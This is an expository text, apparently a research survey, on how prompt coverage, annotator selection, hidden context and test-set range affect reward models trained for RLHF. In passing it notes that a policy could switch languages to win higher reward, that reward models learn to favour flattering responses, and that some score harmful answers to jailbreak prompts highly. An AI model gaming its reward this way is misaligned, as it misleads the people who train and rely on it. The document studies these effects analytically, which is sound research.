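Even if the responses in a dataset vary widely, the weights a reward model learns from them may hold only for the kinds of prompts in the dataset. Some properties of prompts are harmless in this respect. Suppose the reward is the sum of f(x, y), which depends on the prompt and response together, and g(x), which depends on the prompt alone. The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is then

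[f(x, A) + g(x)] − [f(x, B) + g(x)] = f(x, A) − f(x, B)

so g(x) cancels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* proves for any function of the prompt. If people are less satisfied with answers about taxes than with answers about cooking, regardless of what the answers contain, this dissatisfaction has no effect on which answer about taxes they choose.

### Weights that depend on the task

A property of the prompt matters if it changes the weight on a feature of the response, as with length in summaries and creative writing. Statisticians call this an interaction. Let T be 0 if the prompt asks for a summary and 1 if it asks for a story, and let L be the length of a response in hundreds of words. The difference in reward due to length is

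(w + v × T) × (L(A) − L(B))

where w is the weight on length in summaries and v is how much this weight changes for stories. If every prompt asks for a summary, T is always 0 and the data contain no information about v. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider it rare for a prompt's properties to have no such interactions.

Suppose the true weight on length, per 100 words, is −0.6 in summaries and 0.4 in stories. A reward model trained only on summaries learns −0.6 and may apply it to stories too. For two stories that differ by 200 words and are otherwise equal, it would then predict that 23 percent of annotators choose the longer one, when 69 percent actually do. Training on more summaries would make the estimate of −0.6 more precise but would not correct the error on stories.

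Adding some stories doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the model has a single weight on length, its estimate is roughly an average of the two true weights, in which each task counts in proportion to its number of pairs times the variance of its length differences. With 90 percent summaries and equal variances, the estimate is about −0.5. If the standard deviation of the length differences is three times as large among stories, the two tasks count equally and the estimate is about −0.1, which is wrong for both. A model with a separate weight for each task avoids this, but it can learn the weight for stories only from stories. With 100 pairs of stories and a standard deviation of 100 words in their length differences, the standard error of that weight is 0.2, half the size of the weight.

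A neural network reads the prompt, so it can learn separate weights for different prompts, but a narrow dataset does little to train it to do so. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many of the preferred responses are detailed or polite, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weights on these features for all prompts, even where they are irrelevant. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the usual training has trouble separating preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts such as length and format. At the extreme, a model could predict most of the labels from the responses alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) points out that such a model generalizes poorly when a response appears with a different prompt, even if the prompt and the response were both in the training data.

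### An experiment with helpful and harmless prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations of prompt and objective are missing. They used HH-RLHF, which has two subsets. In the helpful subset, the prompts are requests for assistance and the labels mark the more helpful response. In the harmless subset, the prompts are attempts to elicit harmful behavior and the labels mark the less harmful response. The original data therefore don't show which answer to an ordinary request is less harmful, or which answer to a harmful request is more helpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added these missing comparisons in 2024 by generating synthetic labels for each subset under the other objective.

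Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used both sets of labels to control how closely prompt type and objective were correlated. Their parameter ρ is the probability that the two match. At ρ = 1, every label follows the objective of its subset, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gives no information about the objective. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, each with equal numbers of labels for the two objectives, and compared three kinds of reward model. All three received embeddings from Llama-3-8B and a label for the objective, but no label for the prompt type.

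- The base model feeds the embedding and the objective into a single network.
- The multihead model first converts the embedding into a representation that doesn't depend on the objective, then passes it to a separate output network for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds another network, which tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make this guess fail, so that it discards signs of the prompt type that only happen to go with the objective.

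The table shows accuracy on mismatched test cases, such as harmlessness judgments on ordinary requests.

| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the tie was complete, so that the training data contained no mismatched pairs, all three models scored just below 55 percent on mismatched cases and 64 to 68 percent on matched ones. Removing the tie entirely raised accuracy on mismatched cases by 5 points for the base model and 10 points for the adversarial model. The architecture made a smaller difference, with the adversarial model beating the base model by 3 to 5 points whenever the training data contained some mismatched pairs and doing slightly worse when it contained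 none.

Making 10 percent of the training pairs mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half of its total gain, but raised the base model's by only 1 point. As ρ fell from 1 to 0.5, accuracy on matched cases dropped by only 2 to 3 points, presumably because the training set contained half as many of them.

The experiment's main results are weakened by its use of synthetic labels for mismatched cases. At ρ = 1, the models trained only on human labels but were tested on synthetic ones, so some of the improvement at lower values may come from learning how the two kinds of label differ. The experiment is also easier than most real situations, since developers seldom know which objective an annotator had in mind. Still, the result at ρ = 1 matches the theory's prediction for when overlap fails completely.

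### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A deployed reward model may have to score new prompts, new responses or both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate these cases in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a reward model trained on English comparisons of summaries by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

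| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made the model overconfident. One likely reason is that both responses share the prompt, so errors caused by an unfamiliar prompt partly cancel, whereas each response has its own translation errors.

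A narrow set of prompts could still be harmful despite these results. Translating a post doesn't change what makes a good summary of it, so the experiment involved no interaction between task and features. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words, and found that accuracy dropped less than expected even when the prompts were completely random. They interpret this as insensitivity to unfamiliar prompts. But checking a summary's accuracy requires the original post, so the model may have been scoring the summaries mainly on their own qualities. A model that doesn't use the prompt would look robust in this test and still fail on a new task.

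Some newer methods try to make reward models use the prompt more. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a term to the training loss meant to suppress shortcuts unrelated to the prompt. In a test based on 300 preference pairs, the resulting models did not favor longer rewrites with the same content and reacted more strongly to whether a response stayed on topic. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) distinguishes four scenarios by their prompts and responses, and its regularized loss beat the baselines in all four.

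In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a more natural change of prompts, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change only the responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers. The usual kind of reward model was more accurate than the implicit kind under both changes. Razin and colleagues found that implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, but that is a different kind of prompt shift. Mathematics and code are new tasks, while news articles mainly bring new vocabulary to the same task, and implicit models depend heavily on specific words.

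When whole datasets differ, the drop in accuracy can be much larger. A small reward model that Lin, Seto and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF got 70 percent of new HH-RLHF pairs right, but only 55 percent of pairs of summaries. One trained on UltraFeedback, which draws prompts from many sources, got 62 percent of the summary pairs right. On arena data it reached 74 percent, the same as a model trained on arena data. UltraFeedback is also about 15 times as large as the arena dataset, however, so this result is not good evidence that varied prompts help. On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model reached only 58 percent. The datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, so how much of the drop comes from the prompts is unknown.

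### Score levels across prompts

Training on pairs of responses to the same prompt can't determine g(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels when the two scores are subtracted. This is a problem when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by blocking every response below a fixed score, but not when a developer only ranks responses to one prompt.

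Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured how much scores shift between languages. They tested four reward models and four language models prompted as judges on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The evaluators generally ranked the responses well, often with over 90 percent accuracy, but gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English or French. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

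The share of responses that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages when the median score was the threshold for all of them. In one safety test, a model accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked pairs correctly 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. It scored the worse response to a loaded question about free speech and hate speech at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

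If the prompt and both responses are in the same language, any part of the score that depends only on the language belongs to g(x), so it changes neither the training loss nor pairwise accuracy. This explains why such shifts can persist but not why they favor less common languages. The prompted judges, which don't calculate rewards from a Bradley–Terry model, showed a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that scores rise with the model's uncertainty about the text, but uncertainty didn't account for the whole effect. They also suggest that a policy could learn to switch languages for a higher reward. Language would then no longer depend only on the prompt, and the shift wouldn't cancel.

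### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could supply the missing information by comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B))

and the difference between g(x₁) and g(x₂) no longer cancels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory gives no reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and that dropping the restriction makes the labels more reliable.

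Sun and colleagues argue that larger differences in reward are easier to judge. Suppose the rewards of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of s, and the average reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of t. The difference in reward between two random responses then has a variance of 2s² if they share a prompt and 2s² + 2t² if they don't. They assume that an annotator identifies the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where gap is the difference in reward and β measures the annotator's skill. If rewards are normally distributed and β × s = 1, the annotator is right in 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs and, when t equals s, 72.5 percent of pairs with different prompts.

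One study tested whether comparing responses across prompts improves reward models. It used the helpful and harmless data from HH-RLHF, with responses from six language models and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a new prompt. Those trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and varied which two they compared. When they used the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they used the best and worst responses, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had an average gap close to the one between middle-ranked responses, which suggests that ordinary datasets would benefit from comparisons across prompts.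 In a later experiment with several methods of choosing which pairs to label, *Reviving The Classics* (2025) also found that these comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases.

However, the annotator in Sun and colleagues' experiments was another reward model, which also judged the final responses. A reward model gives every response a number, so comparing responses to different prompts is no harder for it than comparing responses to the same prompt. If it was trained on same-prompt pairs, as most are, human choices never determined how its scores for different prompts compare. The experiments therefore show that cross-prompt comparisons can be useful if the annotator applies a consistent scale, but they don't show whether people can apply one.

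Same-prompt comparisons also have a statistical advantage, because they control for everything about the prompt. Suppose people value length at 0.4 points per hundred words, but answers to hard questions are 200 words longer and 1.5 points less satisfying because of the question itself. A typical answer to a hard question then scores 0.7 points below a typical answer to an easy one, and annotators comparing the two choose the shorter answer 67 percent of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones would learn from these cross-prompt pairs that people dislike length.

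*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can compare responses to different prompts. The researchers collected 2,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, with two annotators for each. For summaries of Reddit posts, the annotators agreed 69 percent of the time when both summaries were of the same post and 62 percent when they were of different posts. For answers to requests for help, they agreed 70.1 percent of the time when the request was the same and 68.8 percent when the requests were different. Summaries of different posts may be harder to compare because the annotator has to read two posts instead of one.

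Annotators compared responses to different prompts, each of which had already won or lost against another response to its own prompt. When both had won or both had lost, annotators called 29 percent of the comparisons ties. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the earlier winner only about half the time. This could be noise, but it could also be information that same-prompt comparisons lack, since a response that lost to a strong one can still be better than a response that beat a weak one. In one example, annotators preferred a losing answer about a scratching dog, which suggested dry skin and a bath, to a losing reply that failed to give a chili recipe.

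Bansal and colleagues also trained language models directly on both kinds of comparison. On summaries, an equal mix of the two beat the same number of same-prompt comparisons by 4.2 percentage points. ChatGPT provided the training labels and judged the results, so this improvement also depends on an AI system's judgments.

When annotators compare responses to different prompts, the prompts can also influence their choice. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an answer about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbor's wifi, where annotators may favor the first because the request is harmless. They suggest comparing only responses to similar prompts. This would make the judgments easier to interpret, but it would also reduce the variation between prompts that produces the larger differences in Sun and colleagues' argument. It also wouldn't show what people want from a type of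 task missing from the dataset.

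## Annotators who are selected or select themselves

The labels in a dataset reflect the preferences of the people who compared the responses, however varied the prompts and responses are. Developers narrow this group when they recruit and screen annotators, and again when they discard conflicting judgments. When the labels come from users of a product, the users decide whether to give feedback.

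### How the group narrows

OpenAI hired the InstructGPT annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the respondents, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes current preference datasets as mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. The InstructGPT annotators don't fit this description well, but they were still a narrow group.

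OpenAI screened candidates to find annotators who would notice and handle sensitive content. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses to users' prompts, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and used a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement.

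Labels now also come from user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict "Love" reactions to its assistant. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more of these reactions were more likely to keep using the assistant. They also found that the reactions tended to go to encouraging and positive responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports experiments with five user signals, including thumbs up and thumbs down, for Meta's social chatbots. The developers found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering and relied mainly on paid annotators' comparisons.

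Few users give feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) puts the usual share of rated interactions below a few percent and assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it. Suppose 80 percent of users are satisfied with a response, and dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate it. Then only 57 percent of the ratings will be positive.

This kind of selection is less harmful to a reward model than it looks. If s₁ is the probability that a satisfied user gives feedback and s₀ the probability that a dissatisfied one does, then

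log-odds(positive, among ratings) = log-odds(positive, among all users) + log(s₁ / s₀)

If the ratio is the same for every response, all scores shift by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But the weights change if a feature of the response influences who reacts. Suppose satisfied users give a heart twice as often when the response is encouraging. Since hearts are rare, a model that predicts them adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the score of encouraging responses, even if users are no more satisfied with those responses. Similarly, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation.

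The table sorts these steps into direct and indirect selection.

| Step | Kind of selection | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting from one labor market | Indirect | Availability, language and location |
| Screening for agreement with researchers | Direct | The annotator's preferences |
| Dropping ties and conflicting judgments | Direct | The labels |
| Users choosing whether to react | Direct and indirect | Satisfaction, and the habits of people who react |

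### One weight for people who disagree

Suppose that 80 percent of people have a weight of +1 on a feature such as informality, and 20 percent have a weight of −1. When two responses differ only by one unit of informality, the larger group chooses the more informal response 73 percent of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 27 percent of the time. An unscreened panel therefore chooses it 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27). A Bradley–Terry model that reproduces this share has a weight of 0.57 on informality.

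Suppose the researchers belong to the larger group and screen candidates with 40 comparisons. In ten of these, the responses differ by two units of informality, and the researchers mark the more informal one as better. The other 30 concern qualities on which every candidate agrees with the researchers 85 percent of the time. With a strict cutoff of 75 percent agreement, about 98 percent of the larger group and 10 percent of the smaller group pass. The smaller group's share falls from 20 percent of candidates to about 2 percent of the panel, and the learned weight rises to 0.95.

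Dropping conflicting judgments has a similar effect, even when annotators are not screened. Keeping only the comparisons on which all three annotators agree triples the learned weight, as in the earlier example, and here raises the apparent support for the informal response from 64 to 85 percent.

| Data | Judgments from people who dislike informality | Choices of the more informal response | Learned weight |
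|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened panel | 20% | 64% | 0.57 |
| Screened panel | 2% | 72% | 0.95 |
| Unscreened panel, unanimous verdicts | 13% | 85% | 1.71 |

The filter removes more of the minority's judgments when the responses differ more. If they differ so much that everybody follows their own taste, the filter keeps 64 percent of the majority's judgments and 4 percent of the minority's. The minority then provides only 1.5 percent of the remaining data.

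The screened panel's weight on informality is an estimate for the wrong population, which matters when informality competes with other qualities. Suppose everyone values clarity at 0.8 per unit, and one response is a unit more informal while the other is a unit clearer. People in general choose the more informal response 47 percent of the time, but the screened panel chooses it 54 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the screened panel would favor the response that people in general choose less often.

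A representative panel would correct this error but not the harm from averaging. Nobody in the example has a weight of 0.57. A policy that maximizes the reward becomes more informal with everyone, and a fifth of its users like it less. More annotators would only make the average more precise. The reward model needs information about which kind of user it is scoring for in order to serve both groups.

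The harm from averaging also accumulates across features. Gârbacea gives an example in which 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer caveats, and points out that a user in the minority may also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. With three independent 60/40 splits, only 22 percent of people would be in the majority on all three.

A narrow range of responses hides the disagreement. In the example, the weight that fits an unscreened panel's choices is 0.60 for very small differences in informality, 0.57 for a difference of one unit and 0.41 for a difference of three. A model trained on differences of one unit predicts that 85 percent of choices between responses three units apart go to the more informal one, but the true share is 77 percent. For a difference of ten units it predicts nearly 100 percent, but the true share can never exceed 80 percent,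 because the smaller group prefers the more formal response however large the difference is.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator was told to apply. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count.

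The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it wins against the other responses:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. Under these conditions, the learned rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The probability in the formula is an average over people, so it reflects how many would choose a response but not how much it matters to them.

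Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admission. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes, and the information lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but responses that mention it lose 80 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor responses that omit it.

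The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, and these are the only two responses, A gets the higher reward. Adding a third response, C, that is a slightly worse version of B can reverse this order. If everyone prefers B to C, and the same 60 percent prefer A to both, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent, so B gets the highest reward. With a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model, adding C would not change the order of A and B. When people disagree, a model that often writes weaker variants of one answer can therefore raise that answer's learned reward.

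Sometimes the averaging is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Normally distributed errors of judgment satisfy this condition, but differences in the weights people give to features do not, because people disagree more about a response that has more of a contested feature. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings would contain the missing information only if people used the scale in the same way.

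One study trained reward models to estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. On HH-RLHF, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in estimated utility for the helpful data and 77 percent for the harmless data, but only 53 percent for the combined data, so the method detected the hidden difference in criteria. The study also tested pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of the prompts. When the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate from the new models, that share fell to 20 or 13 percent, depending on the version, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 2 points. Ranking answers this way can help a policy avoid those on which the criteria conflict, but it doesn't show which users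 want which answer.

### Why agreement depends on range

Developers often take low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor work. Agreement also depends on how different the responses are, for the same reason that a test's reliability depends on who takes it. If r is the reliability of a set of ratings, errors make up a share 1 − r of their variance. If the errors stay the same size while the total variance shrinks by a factor of u², their share grows to (1 − r)/u². The reliability in the restricted sample is therefore

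1 − (1 − r) / u²

With r = 0.80 and u = 0.7, this is 1 − 0.20/0.49, or about 0.59. At u = 0.5 it is only 0.20, even though the annotators are equally careful in every case.

The same happens with pairwise choices. If two annotators have identical preferences and the responses differ by 2 points in reward, each annotator picks the better one 88 percent of the time, and the two agree on 79 percent of pairs. If the responses differ by half a point, the annotators agree on only 53 percent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes this difficulty in an early RLHF project, where many pairs consisted of similar outputs from a single policy and had no clear right answer. The low agreement made it hard to check the annotators' work.

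InstructGPT's annotators, who were screened for agreement with researchers, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. These rates are difficult to interpret because the two groups may not have compared equally similar responses, so the gap doesn't prove that screening was useless. But it gives no evidence that screening made the annotators more consistent with each other.

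Screening is still worthwhile, because careless annotators also distort the weights. If everyone has a weight of +1 on a feature but 20 percent of annotators click at random, the learned weight falls to 0.78. The 40-question test described above would let through only about one random clicker in a thousand, but it would also remove 90 percent of the people who sincerely disagree. Attention checks are less likely to exclude people for disagreeing, because their correct answers don't depend on taste.

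Collecting several judgments per pair also reduces random error without excluding any annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common judgment of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Annotators also reported their confidence, and low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones but better than no labels.

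Newer results are consistent with this. *CharacterFlywheel* collected three judgments for each pair and trained reward models on different versions of the data. It tested each model on unanimous pairs and on a set with one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The table gives the accuracy of the models that score each response separately.

| Training data | Random single judgments | Unanimous pairs |
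|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgments, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgment per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Filtering the training data made almost no difference, even on the unanimous test pairs. The choice of test set mattered far more, since even the untrained baseline scored 8 points higher on unanimous pairs. The developers prefer the unanimous test set because it shows progress that label noise would hide. But it leaves out cases where people want different things, so it can't measure how well a model handles them. The developers caution that the labels were about how engaging a response was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

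### Whether the annotators' backgrounds matter

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the composition of a panel affects the models trained on its ratings. They had 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

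Models trained on ratings from liberal participants scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about as large. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores. The trained models were policies, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models.

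The same researchers compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping all ratings reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, using only one rater by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak support for this, because raters disagreed about 85 percent of the pairs, which left little data. The comparison between averaging and using one rater is fairer, since both give one rating per pair. But averaging also reduces random error, which could explain its advantage even if all raters had the same values.

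*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines reward models directly by having them score the answer options of opinion surveys. The models consistently favored the opinions of some demographic groups over those of others. The order of the groups was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on one survey. These patterns could come from the annotators, but also from the pretrained language models that reward models are built on.

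But demographics are a poor guide to individual preferences. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) used five datasets to test whether language models can learn to predict a person's ratings of texts. Demographic attributes alone were not enough, but examples of the person's earlier ratings improved the predictions considerably. Similarly, most of the variation in values in Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey was within countries. A demographically balanced panel can correct the average for differences between groups, but most of the disagreement is within groups, and balancing doesn't address it.

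Knowing the group doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of its preferences either. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether language models could read a description of a Reddit community and pick the response its members would prefer from about four options. The best of 17 models was right 40 percent of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers.

### Reward models and stated preferences

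A user can reveal some hidden context by stating a preference in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models then adjust their scores. The benchmark has 1,097 items from chat, creative writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt for each response so that this response fit it better than the other three. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

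Zhou and Li evaluated 24 reward models, including language models prompted to act as judges. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model scored the fitting response above another response, and best-of-four accuracy is how often it ranked the fitting response first. Consistency is how often a model ranked all the responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Model | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
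|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Skywork, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, did as well as a prompted language model almost thirty times its size and was much more consistent. But even the best models failed to put the fitting response first in half of the cases. Some gap between pairwise and best-of-four accuracy is expected, since a model that independently got each of three comparisons right 70 percent of the time would rank the fitting response first only 34 percent of the time.

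Skywork's pairwise accuracy was about 73 percent on chat and safety but 66 percent on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that solutions to mathematical and programming problems vary less in style, so the responses were harder to tell apart. If so, the lower score partly reflects a restricted range in the test rather than a weaker ability to follow preferences.

Language models wrote both the responses and the preferences in RMGAP, and the researchers checked a fifth of the items by hand. No annotators chose between the responses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a reward model performs for people whose preferences differ from those of its training annotators. It tests an easier case, in which the prompt contains the information that distinguishes one group from another. Most users don't describe their tastes in their prompts, so the reward model has to rely on the average preferences it learned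 from its annotators.

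## Reward model accuracy on test sets and under optimization

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs, but this accuracy also depends on how much the responses in those pairs differ. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with exactly the right scores matches 55 percent of the labels when two responses differ by 0.2 in true reward, and 88 percent when they differ by 2.

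### Accuracy and the gap between responses

Real test sets mix small and large gaps. If the gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, a perfect reward model is 60 percent accurate when the standard deviation is 0.5, 67 percent when it is 1, and 78 percent when it is 2.

Narrow test pairs also make reward models look more alike. Suppose a second reward model's predicted gaps correlate at 0.70 with the true ones. Its accuracy is 68 percent on the widest of these test sets, ten points below the perfect model's, and 57 percent on the narrowest, three points below. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the narrow test may not show which model is better.

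Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), on an early family of chat models, breaks down accuracy in this way. Annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, and the developers calculated accuracy separately for each rating. The last column gives the gap at which a perfect Bradley–Terry model would have the same accuracy as the helpfulness model.

| Stated preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Equivalent gap |
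|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 0.7 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 0.4 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 0.2 |

The helpfulness model's overall accuracy was 63.2 percent. The same model would have scored 74 percent on a test set with equal numbers of pairs from the top two rows, and 58 percent on one with equal numbers from the bottom two. Some of this difference may come from mistaken labels, since annotators who state a strong preference are less likely to have clicked the wrong response. Meta's developers thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the policy.

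Newer benchmarks differ in a similar way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) built a test set called PPE from users' votes between responses from 20 strong chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one correct response with three incorrect ones. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on pairs from both sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with 69 percent of the users' votes but picked the right response in 92 percent of the RewardBench 2 pairs. Every other model also scored at least 19 points higher on RewardBench 2. The size of the quality gaps between responses is probably not the only reason, because users' votes also reflect individual taste.

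### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

A benchmark is useful if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies. Researchers test this by correlating benchmark scores with policy quality across reward models. Range restriction can weaken this correlation if the reward models are similar in quality, or if the responses in the benchmark are so similar that even quite different reward models get similar scores.

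Malik and colleagues measured two outcomes. The simpler one was best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses to each prompt. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar tendency for code and mathematics.

This correlation depended on varied responses. Malik and colleagues first used stronger models to write the responses, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice among their 16 responses made little difference. Results on the various tests did not correlate with one another when these models were used, so the researchers switched to a weaker one.

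The other outcome was the quality of a policy after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested this with 17 reward models. Nine were reasonably good and shared the policy's base model and training prompts. Three were weak, including some that the researchers deliberately made bad by training them on reversed labels. The other five had high benchmark scores but a different base model or different training prompts. The published scores give the following correlations with average performance after PPO.

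| Reward models | Number | Benchmark scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and matched | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | −0.26 |
| Good and weak, all matched | 12 | 6.1 to 68.5 | 0.88 |
| Good and matched, plus mismatched | 14 | 49.8 to 72.6 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | 6.1 to 72.6 | 0.72 |

Even the sign of the correlation therefore depends on which reward models are included. Range restriction explains part of the difference between the first two rows, because benchmark scores have a standard deviation of only 6 among the nine good models, compared with 19 among all 12 matched models. If the relationship were linear, this narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.88 to about 0.5.

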